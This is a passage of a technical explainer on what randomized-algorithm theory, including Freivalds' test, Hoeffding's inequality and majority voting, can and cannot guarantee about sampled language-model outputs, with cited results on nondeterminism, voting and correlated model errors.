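# What randomized algorithm theory can and cannot guarantee about language model outputs

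## What does a guarantee for a randomized algorithm promise, and how does a language model differ?

A randomized algorithm makes random choices while it runs, so it may take different steps and return different answers when given the same input twice. Computer scientists accept this because randomness often makes algorithms faster, and because they can usually prove how often the answer is wrong or how long a run is likely to last. The standard example is testing whether a number is prime. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Randomness Improves Algorithms*, researchers did not find a way to do this without randomness until 2002, and in practice their method is far slower than the best randomized tests.

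A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents, also makes random choices. It writes its output one piece at a time and draws each piece from a probability distribution. *LLMs Are Randomized Algorithms* (Kanade, 2025) places such models in a family that computer scientists have studied for more than fifty years. The classification has practical appeal because the theory of randomized algorithms offers many ways to make an unreliable procedure reliable, such as running it again, taking a vote over several runs, or checking the answer before using it. Engineers now do all three with language models.

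But the recipes come with conditions. To interpret such a guarantee, a reader needs to know which event it covers, what the probability is taken over, what it assumes, and what happens when an assumption fails. For language models, most of the difficulty is in what the probability is taken over.

### Monte Carlo and Las Vegas algorithms

A guarantee for a randomized algorithm applies to each fixed input, however awkward. The only randomness is in the algorithm's own choices, which the literature calls its coins. A Monte Carlo algorithm may give a wrong answer, but the probability of error has a proven bound. A Las Vegas algorithm never gives a wrong answer, but its running time is random. László Babai coined the name "Las Vegas" in 1979 as a counterpart to "Monte Carlo".

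Quicksort, a method for putting a list in order, shows why an algorithm might make random choices. The program picks one entry as a pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger entries, and sorts each part the same way. If it always picks the first entry, it is fast on most lists but very slow on one that is already sorted, making about 500 billion comparisons for a million entries. If it picks its pivots at random, the expected number is about 25 million for every list of that length, including the sorted one. An unlucky choice of pivots can still make a run slow, but no list makes this likely, and a second run on the same list will probably be fast.

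Stopping a Las Vegas algorithm early turns it into a Monte Carlo algorithm. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k, since otherwise the large values alone would push the average above its own value. So a program with a cut-off at twenty times its expected running time fails to finish with probability at most 1/20. Restarting gives a smaller bound within the same total time limit. With a cut-off at twice the expected time, each run fails with probability at most 1/2, and ten runs with fresh random bits all fail with probability at most 1/1,024.

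Turning a Monte Carlo algorithm into a Las Vegas algorithm requires an exact checker, which accepts right answers and never accepts wrong ones. The new algorithm runs the Monte Carlo algorithm, checks the answer, and repeats until an answer passes. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of runs is 1/p. If p is zero, the loop never ends. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, the combined procedure is still a Monte Carlo algorithm, and its error rate has to be worked out. Both problems are common when a language model retries against a checker.

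### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that remains the usual first example of a Monte Carlo algorithm. Suppose someone supplies three n-by-n matrices A, B and C and claims that C is the product AB. The test checks the claim without multiplying A by B:

1. Flip n fair coins to get a vector r of zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
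3. If A(Br) and Cr differ, reject the claim. If they agree, accept it.

A correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D be the difference AB − C, which has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The wrong product passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. That entry is the sum of the entries in row i of D in the columns where r has a one. Suppose we flip the coin for column j last. The other coins fix a partial sum s, and the last coin either leaves it at s or adds the nonzero entry. These two results are different and equally likely, so entry i is zero with probability at most 1/2.

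A small example shows that the bound can be tight. Suppose the true product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the claimed product has the columns swapped, giving rows (6, 5) and (8, 7). Of the four possible vectors r, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each pick out a single column and reveal the error. The other two miss it, because (0, 0) gives zero for both matrices and (1, 1) adds the two columns, which gives the same totals in either order.

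A test that may miss half of all errors is not much use by itself, but twenty runs with fresh coin flips all miss an error with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This technique, called amplification, lowers the chance of error by running a procedure several times and combining the results. It takes especially little computation here because the error is one-sided: a rejection is always right, so one rejection in twenty runs is enough to reject.

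The test is useful only if it takes less computation than redoing the multiplication. Each run takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026, with the exponent formalized in the proof checker Lean, that the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows as n to the power 9/4 and that no method has a smaller exponent. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would have made multiplying almost as fast as checking. Ordinary software uses methods with exponents larger than 9/4, so the test saves more in practice. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while twenty runs of the test take six billion.

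The guarantee bounds the probability that a wrong product passes. This probability is taken only over the coin flips, so the bound holds for every A, B and C, even if an adversary who has read the program picks them. The adversary must not know the coin flips, because anyone who has seen the vectors in advance can, for large enough matrices, build a wrong C that agrees with AB on all twenty of them. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, A(Br) and Cr can differ in their last digits even when C is right, so a practical version needs a tolerance and a new analysis of which wrong products that tolerance lets through.

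The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a wrong product passes all twenty runs. The chance that a product is wrong given that it passed can be much higher. If only one submitted product in a million were correct, about half of those that passed could still be wrong. Calculating this second probability requires knowing how often submitted products are wrong, which no analysis of the coin flips can provide.

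### Two-sided error and Hoeffding's inequality

Many Monte Carlo algorithms can give a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no", so no single run is decisive. The usual remedy is to take the majority answer of many runs, which is usually analysed with Hoeffding's inequality. This is a concentration inequality, which bounds how far an average of random quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. If k independent random quantities each lie between 0 and 1, and their average has expected value μ, then the probability that the average is μ − t or lower is at most exp(−2kt²).

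In a vote, each run scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each run is right with probability 60%, the expected average is 0.6. The majority can be wrong only if the average drops to 0.5 or lower, so t is 0.1 and the error is at most exp(−0.02k), which falls below 1% at k = 231. This bound is loose. The actual error of a 231-way vote is about 0.1%, and around 130 runs would have been enough for 1%.

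The number of runs needed depends mainly on how far each run's chance of being right is above one half. If that chance is 1/2 + g, a majority vote over ln(1/δ)/(2g²) runs is enough to bring the probability of error down to δ. At 75% per run, 37 runs bring the error below 1%, while at 51% it takes about 23,000. Reducing the error further takes comparatively few additional runs. At 60% per run, 691 runs bring it below one in a million, which is only three times the number needed for 1%. With two possible answers, voting increases the error if each run is right less than half the time. At 40% per run, a 231-way vote is wrong more than 99% of the time.

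The proof relies on the runs being independent. The shortfall of run i is μᵢ − Xᵢ, where Xᵢ is the run's score and μᵢ is its expected value. For any positive number s, we apply Markov's inequality to e raised to s times the total shortfall. Because the runs are independent, the expected value of this exponential is a product of k factors, one per run. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability of a total shortfall of kt or more is therefore at most exp(−skt + ks²/8), and choosing s = 4t gives exp(−2kt²). If the runs share their coins, the product step fails. In the extreme case, all 231 runs give the same answer, and the error stays at 40%.

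Freivalds' test is one-sided, so even if each run misses half of all errors, seven runs bring the chance of missing an error below 1%. Repetition cannot improve a two-sided test that is wrong half the time, because its answers are no better than coin flips.

### How a language model draws its output

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes such a model as a conditional probability function, which takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. The model's network first turns the text into a list of numbers, h. It then gives each token i in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, of zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and offset learned for that token. The softmax formula converts each score into a probability by dividing e^(zᵢ) by the sum of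 e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If each token in a 500-token answer had a 99% chance, the whole answer had a chance of less than 1%. Two runs on the same prompt will therefore usually produce different texts, even when the model is nearly certain at every step. Many of those texts may be equally good, so the useful quantity is the per-prompt success probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt is acceptable, meaning that it meets the stated standard for that prompt. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the acceptable answers, though no one could list them all.

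Users can change the distribution with a setting called temperature. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax formula. If two tokens have logits that differ by 1, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the leading token has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1. Its chance rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and 98% at 0.25, and falls to 62% at temperature 2. Because dividing by zero is undefined, at temperature 0 the program instead takes the token with the highest probability every time, which is known as greedy decoding. Temperature changes how often the model gives each answer, but it has no direct connection with whether the most probable answer is correct.

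Fortnow also points out that the softmax formula never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle every output is possible, though these probabilities can be exponentially small. In practice, many systems set the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero. A setting called top-p, for example, restricts each draw to the most probable tokens that together make up a given share of the probability, such as 95%.

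A language model with its sampler fits the definition of a randomized algorithm, but its random choices play a different role. Freivalds' test works because, for any wrong product, at least half of the possible random vectors expose the error. Nobody has a comparable argument that, on every prompt, more than some known fraction of a language model's draws lead to an acceptable answer. Training tends to make useful answers more likely, but it gives no lower bound on their probability for any particular prompt. Von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that training can instil randomized algorithms in transformers, the network design that most language models use, but ordinary language-model training does not aim to do this.

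### Why outputs vary even at temperature zero

The same prompt often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the model makes no random choices. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers in the model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

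*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes changes in the order of addition between identical requests mainly to batch size. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the number of requests in each batch depends on how busy the server is. The programs that multiply matrices add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so each user's result depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. The post rejects the common explanation that the order changes because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Running a language model normally involves no step in which the finishing order matters, and processing the same batch twice gives results that are identical to the last bit.

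Slight differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B for 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After Thinking Machines modified the programs to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

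Hardware can also affect a model's output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations when it used the common 16-bit format BF16. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. At one point where two answers diverged, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%. Reasoning models are especially exposed because they write long texts, and one early change can alter everything after it.

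Later work has narrowed the problem. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of additions in the linear layers, which do most of the computation, and got bit-identical results from those layers on three generations of GPU. They also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so the same test run on a different day has a different input. When a series of tests ran over two calendar days, this alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different outputs on different GPUs.

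This kind of variation is a poor substitute for random coin flips. Hoeffding's inequality needs independent draws from a fixed distribution, but server load follows no known distribution, and two requests sent a second apart are likely to meet similar conditions. Someone who sends a prompt eleven times at temperature zero may get the same answer every time or several different answers, and the theory cannot predict which.

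### A guarantee for every input and an average over prompts

Even if we ignore numerical noise and assume that the sampler's draws are independent, the usual measure of a language model differs from a classical guarantee. The classical guarantee bounds the probability of failure for every input: over fresh coins, the algorithm breaks its specification with probability at most δ. Language models are usually measured by a benchmark score, which estimates the average per-prompt success probability over the distribution of prompts that the test questions are supposed to come from. A single score therefore mixes two sources of chance, the draw of the prompt and the draw of the answer.

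Two hypothetical models both score 90% on questions with one short correct answer. The steady model is right 90% of the time on every prompt. The split model is always right on 90% of prompts and never right on the rest, where it may repeat the same wrong answer or give different wrong ones.

| | Steady model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 90% | 90% |
| Both of two answers right | 81% | 90% |
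| Error of a 3-way vote | 2.8% | 10% |
| Error of an 11-way vote | about 0.03% | 10% |
| Accuracy if the split model's bad prompts become half of all prompts | 90% | 50% |

Amplification works on the steady model as the theory predicts. For the 11-way vote, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 3% on the error, and the exact binomial calculation gives 0.03%. Amplification does not help the split model, whose errors depend on the prompt rather than the random draw, so even a thousand votes would leave its error at 10%. Resampling until an exact checker accepts an answer would also fail on the prompts this model always gets wrong, because the loop would never end.

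As the last row of the table shows, the steady model's guarantee holds for any distribution of prompts. The split model's 90% accuracy depends on the test set as well as the model. If users send a different mix of prompts, its accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%, and a user who wants it to fail can make it fail every time. Quicksort has a similar weakness when it always takes the first entry as its pivot. It is fast on average over shuffled lists but slow on lists that are already sorted.

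Distinguishing the two models requires at least two answers per prompt. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) gives the mathematics. Let q be the probability of a correct answer on a prompt, which varies across prompts. Single-answer accuracy is the average of q. The rate at which two independent answers are both right is the average of q², and the accuracy of a three-way vote is the average of 3q² − 2q³. Voting accuracy therefore depends on how q is distributed across prompts, not only on its average.

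Testing a model with two answers per prompt cannot always show how much voting would help, even with unlimited test data. Suppose one model has q = 60% on half of all prompts and 100% on the other half, while another has q = 90% on four-fifths of prompts and 40% on the rest. Both are right 80% of the time, and both give two right answers on 68% of prompts, so no test with two answers per prompt can distinguish them. Yet on yes-or-no questions, a 231-way vote raises the first model's accuracy above 99% and leaves the second's at about 80%, because voting makes the second model less accurate on the prompts where q = 40%.

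Real models fall between steady and split. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models 32 independent attempts at each of several computer tasks, such as configuring a server, and graded every attempt with the task's automatic test. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42% of single attempts and at least once on 85% of the tasks. On a harder benchmark of 89 tasks, the figures were 21.6% and 56.2%. Many tasks that the model seems unable to do are therefore tasks it sometimes succeeds at, and repetition can help with these. But on about 39 of the 89 harder tasks, all 32 attempts failed.

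Qwen3.5-9B failed one of those tasks in all 32 attempts, while the larger model GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. The small model had estimated its chance of success at 88% beforehand, so a model's own estimate may give little warning of failure. Still, 32 failures do not prove that the success probability is zero. A success probability of 9% would produce 32 straight failures about one time in twenty, so bounding it properly takes an exact confidence interval.

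Rare failures are harder to see than rare successes, because evaluators often take only a few samples per prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 samples for each combination of prompt and temperature, and concluded that three or fewer samples cannot reveal how reliable a model is under repeated use. For example, a prompt that produces a bad answer 2% of the time will pass a three-sample test 94% of the time, then produce about 200 bad answers in 10,000 uses. Taking more samples per prompt also does not replace testing more prompts. A test of 100 prompts with 32 samples each yields 3,200 answers, but still samples only 100 prompts from the population.

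All of this assumes that someone can tell whether an answer is right. Freivalds' test checks whether AB = C, which is either true or false for any three matrices. Computer tasks with automatic tests come fairly close to that. A request for a summary, a piece of advice or a letter has many acceptable answers, and people may disagree about which ones they are. For these requests, "probability of error" has no definite meaning until someone states a standard and a way to apply it. Voting also stops working, since eleven sampled letters will all be different. An evaluator with a grading procedure can still count how often most of the eleven pass, and *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* defines vote accuracy for structured outputs this way, but a deployed system can't use that count to choose which letter to send.

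## When does asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer help?

Taking the majority answer helps when the right answer is the model's most likely answer but a single sample often misses it. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting makes the model wrong more often. This applies to questions with short answers that a program can compare exactly, such as a number, an option letter, or a yes or no.

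The usual method, self-consistency, samples several answers at a temperature above zero, each with its own written reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. This is a plurality vote, since the winner may have fewer than half of the votes. In the best-known early result, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that on harder mathematics and science questions, voting also beat more elaborate methods, such as asking a model to revise its answer several times.

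### A vote converges on the most likely answer

For a fixed prompt with m possible answers, let γ be the gap between the probabilities of the most likely answer and the runner-up, and draw K independent samples. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the majority vote converges to the most likely answer by comparing that answer with one rival at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the most likely answer, −1 if it gives the rival, and 0 otherwise. The expected score per sample is at least γ, and the rival ties or wins only if the total score is zero or less. Since each score lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−Kγ²/2). Summing this bound over the m − 1 rivals shows that the vote fails to return the most likely answer with probability at most (m − 1)·exp(−Kγ²/2).

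Drawing 2·ln((m − 1)/δ)/γ² samples is enough to bring that probability down to δ. With four options and δ = 1%, that is 127 samples for a gap of 30 percentage points and 1,141 for a gap of 10. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples. With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to the one for a majority vote, because a run that is right with probability 1/2 + g has a gap of 2g.

These counts are higher than necessary. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a tighter bound. The chance that a rival answer with probability p₂ ties or beats a leading answer with probability p₁ in K samples is at most exp(−K(√p₁ − √p₂)²). If the four options have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, this bound requires 642 samples instead of 1,141, and the true number is about 375 by a normal approximation.

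Neither proof requires the leading answer to be right. If the right answer is the one with 30%, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 642 samples is right less than 1% of the time. Voting removes the randomness of sampling but not systematic error. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most likely value.

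The right answer can win with much less than half of the probability if the wrong answers are scattered. If it has 30% and ten wrong answers have 7% each, its lead over each is 23 points, and 262 samples are enough for 99% reliability. If one wrong answer has 35% instead, the vote converges on that answer. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that the number of correct samples is therefore not enough to determine how a vote would have gone. Suppose two of five samples are right. The vote is right if the three wrong answers all differ, tied if two of them match, and wrong if all three match. Evaluating voting from old logs therefore requires the answers as well as the grades.

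### Accuracy with unlimited votes

Leaving ties aside, the accuracy of a vote with unlimited samples equals the share of prompts for which the model's most likely answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this account on 13 open models and five sets of mathematics, knowledge and science questions. They estimated each model's answer distribution on each question from up to 90 samples, then used these distributions to predict the accuracy of votes of up to 30 samples. The predictions differed from the observed accuracy by 0.48 percentage points on average.

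Most of these votes barely improved accuracy. The prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, and for the 11 models that complied, going from one sample to 30 changed accuracy by at most 1.0 point in either direction. The two models that reasoned first despite the prompt gained 7.2 and 2.8 points. Written reasoning can go wrong in many different ways, so voting has more random error to remove.

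The right answer often appeared among the samples but lost the vote. On GSM8K, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time on average across the models, while at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of problems. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for one model, more problems had at least one right sample, but voting accuracy stayed the same because the extra variety went to wrong answers. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) finds that, in general, more varied samples improve a vote over unlimited samples only if they make the right answer the most common one.

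A small average gain can also come with large losses on individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70. This pattern follows from the convergence result. If a model gives the right answer to a question 34% of the time, voting can add up to 66 points when that answer is the most common one and subtract up to 34 when it is not.

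Bahuguna found that how strongly the samples agree is an unreliable guide to which questions to vote on. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. These are small models on questions that are very hard for them, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger models. But for any model, strong agreement shows only that it gives one answer much more often than any other. Checking whether such answers tend to be right requires questions with known answers.

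### How two graded answers per question bound the gain

An evaluator who knows the right answers can learn a good deal about yes-or-no tasks from just two samples per prompt. As the previous section explained, these samples give μ, the average of q across prompts, and ν, the average of q², where q is the probability of a right answer on a prompt. The variance of q across prompts is then ν − μ².

To work out the accuracy of a three-way vote, the only missing quantity is the average of q³. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* bounds it with a short argument. For any number a, the product q(q − a)² is never negative, so its average is not negative either. Choosing a = ν/μ shows that the average of q³ is at least ν²/μ. The same step with (1 − q)(q − b)² gives an upper limit, and the result is

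ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) ≤ accuracy of a three-way vote ≤ 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

The range cannot be narrowed, because each end is reached by some population of prompts. For the previous section's two models, which are right 80% of the time and give two right answers on 68% of prompts, a three-way vote must be right between 82.4% and 88.4% of the time, so it is certain to do better than a single answer. For an unlimited vote, the range is 69% to 100%. Two samples per prompt can therefore be enough to tell whether a three-way vote helps, but not whether a vote of a thousand would help or hurt.

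The lower bound implies that a three-sample vote is certain to improve accuracy if a single answer is right more than half the time and pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In the example, these pair rates are 24% and 8%. A three-sample vote cannot change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two samples disagree. For yes-or-no questions, a bound in Fortuna and Bertalanič limits the change from a vote over unlimited samples to the full disagreement rate.

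The paper on two calls tested these bounds on QQP, where a model decides whether two questions ask the same thing, and QNLI, where it decides whether a sentence answers a question. Each main test drew 6,144 examples and sampled two answers to each:

- **QQP with Llama 3.1-8B.** Exactly one answer was right on 2,310 examples and neither on 966. After allowing for sampling error, the bound guaranteed a gain of at least 0.70 points from three votes. A third answer on 1,024 of the examples showed a gain of 3.22 points.
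- **QNLI with Phi-4-mini.** The counts were 1,770 and 709, the guaranteed gain was 0.72 points, and the observed gain was 4.65.
- **QNLI with Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2**, a separate test on 8,192 examples. The two answers disagreed on only 51, which limits the gain from three votes to 0.46 points.

The two guaranteed gains hold jointly with 95% confidence, for questions drawn from the same population as the test.

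The models with large gains had room to improve partly because the tests made their answers erratic. Both ran at temperature 2, and the QNLI test also varied the wording of the question at random. On the same 1,024 QNLI examples, three votes reached 81.15%, while a single answer to a fixed, direct wording reached 84.28%. The gain from voting is measured against single answers from the same noisy setup, and a better prompt may help more. Voting can also change how models rank. Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 trailed Llama at temperature 0.2 by 0.86 points on single answers but led it by 1.04 points after five votes.

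The method assumes that the two answers are independent once the prompt is fixed. A system that sometimes returns a stored copy of an earlier answer breaks this assumption. In a simulation of such a system, the first two answers always agreed, so the calculated range shrank to a single value. The true accuracy of larger votes differed from that value by up to 0.78 points.

### Votes from different models

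If one model's most likely answer is wrong, asking other models may help, but how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation ρ between two models' errors across questions, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together.

Suppose k voters have the same error variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

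variance of the average = (σ²/k)·(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n, so k votes with pairwise correlation ρ reduce variance as much as n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. As k grows, n rises towards a limit of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.25, ten votes are equivalent to 3.1 independent votes, a hundred are equivalent to 3.9, and the limit is four.

This ceiling limits how much adding voters can steady the average, not how accurate a vote can be. The first of the two 80% models, with q = 60% on half of all prompts and 100% on the rest, has ρ = 0.25, so it never has more than four effective votes. Yet on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote over unlimited samples from it is right on every prompt. For repeated samples from one model, ρ equals the variance of q divided by μ(1 − μ), so it measures only how unevenly the model's success is spread over prompts. The steady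 90% model from the previous section has ρ = 0, and the split model, which always succeeds or always fails on any given prompt, has ρ = 1.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes more directly, by counting how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, against the one-third expected if models picked among the three wrong options at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard with more options per question, it was 42.3%, against 12.7% expected at random. The rate was higher for pairs with the same developer or architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities, so better models may be less useful as checks on one another.

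### Shared difficulty and shared training

Correlated errors have at least two sources. Some questions are hard, ambiguous or badly written, so any voter is likely to miss them. Models also learn from overlapping data by similar methods, which can give them the same misconceptions. When one model answers repeatedly with fresh random draws, its answers are independent once the prompt is fixed, so its errors are correlated only because its error rate varies from prompt to prompt. With different models, both sources are present, and a single value of ρ doesn't show how much each contributes.

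Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate the effect of item difficulty from other reasons that models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The mean correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes and any number of similar judges worth at most about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when it was divided into finer levels.

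Shared training does not explain all of the rest, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a language model. Some items may be easy for people but misleading for every model. A closer test compares models with different training on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that two judges built from the same Qwen model and trained with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. The difference suggests that shared training has an effect, though the errors of different models were still far from independent.

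A benchmark of Colombian law shows both sources of shared error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions were unanswerable because they referred to a document that the prompt did not include or, in one case, had a misprinted option.

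At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer them but that no unsupervised rule can recover it. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least one of fifteen voters guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

Nor was the vote useless. It beat 11 of the 15 models, and other panels show a similar pattern:

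| Panel | Average member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| 9 models, pairs of sentences (Kohli) | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| 5 models, mathematics, knowledge and science (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 61.0% | 83.2% | 86.8% |

Voting is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Someone with enough graded questions to identify the best model will often do as well or better using it alone. The vote can do worse than its best member partly because it gives weak models the same weight as strong ones. *Best-of-∞* (2025) gives a way to calculate better weights, and notes that a weak model can still contribute if its strengths complement the others'. In Kohli's tests, however, weighted voting and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and what independent voters would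 achieve, even with access to the correct labels.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Selecting the panel for diversity reduces errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write. They compressed pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, together and separately, and corrected for length and for how often each character code appeared. Two models count as similar if their texts compress well together. They then compared the 200 most diverse of about 500,000 possible five-model panels with panels of equally accurate models on ten benchmarks.

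When at least three of the five models had to agree, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for the other panels. Diversity thus removed about a tenth of the wrong answers, though on some of those questions no answer got three votes. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning removed fewer errors.

The formula for two models being wrong together helps to explain why the benefit is modest. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

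p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each err 20% of the time, cutting the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a similar imbalance for 15 models judging whether claims were true, with each model's verdict read from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

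Majority voting ignores the reasoning behind each answer, even though that reasoning sometimes shows that a minority answer is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find the steps where competing solutions differ and pick the better-supported branch. This raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points on average over majority voting. On GSM8K problems where the majority was wrong but a minority answer was right, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time. These results are evidence against the claim that no rule can find the right answer when the majority is wrong, but the auditing model can also make mistakes.

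## Can voting keep a million dependent steps free of error?

Voting can keep a very long task free of error if the right answer has a clear lead at every step. Each dependent step starts from the result of the one before, so one uncorrected mistake can spoil everything after it. A model that errs on 1% of steps makes its first mistake after about 100 steps on average. To have a 99% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, it would need an error rate of about one in 100 million.

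*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a task of this length. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

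### One model call for each move

MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. Each call receives the rules, a written strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and must return the next move and the resulting position. A program passes the winning position to the next step and discards the rest of the text, so the model never has to read a long record of earlier reasoning.

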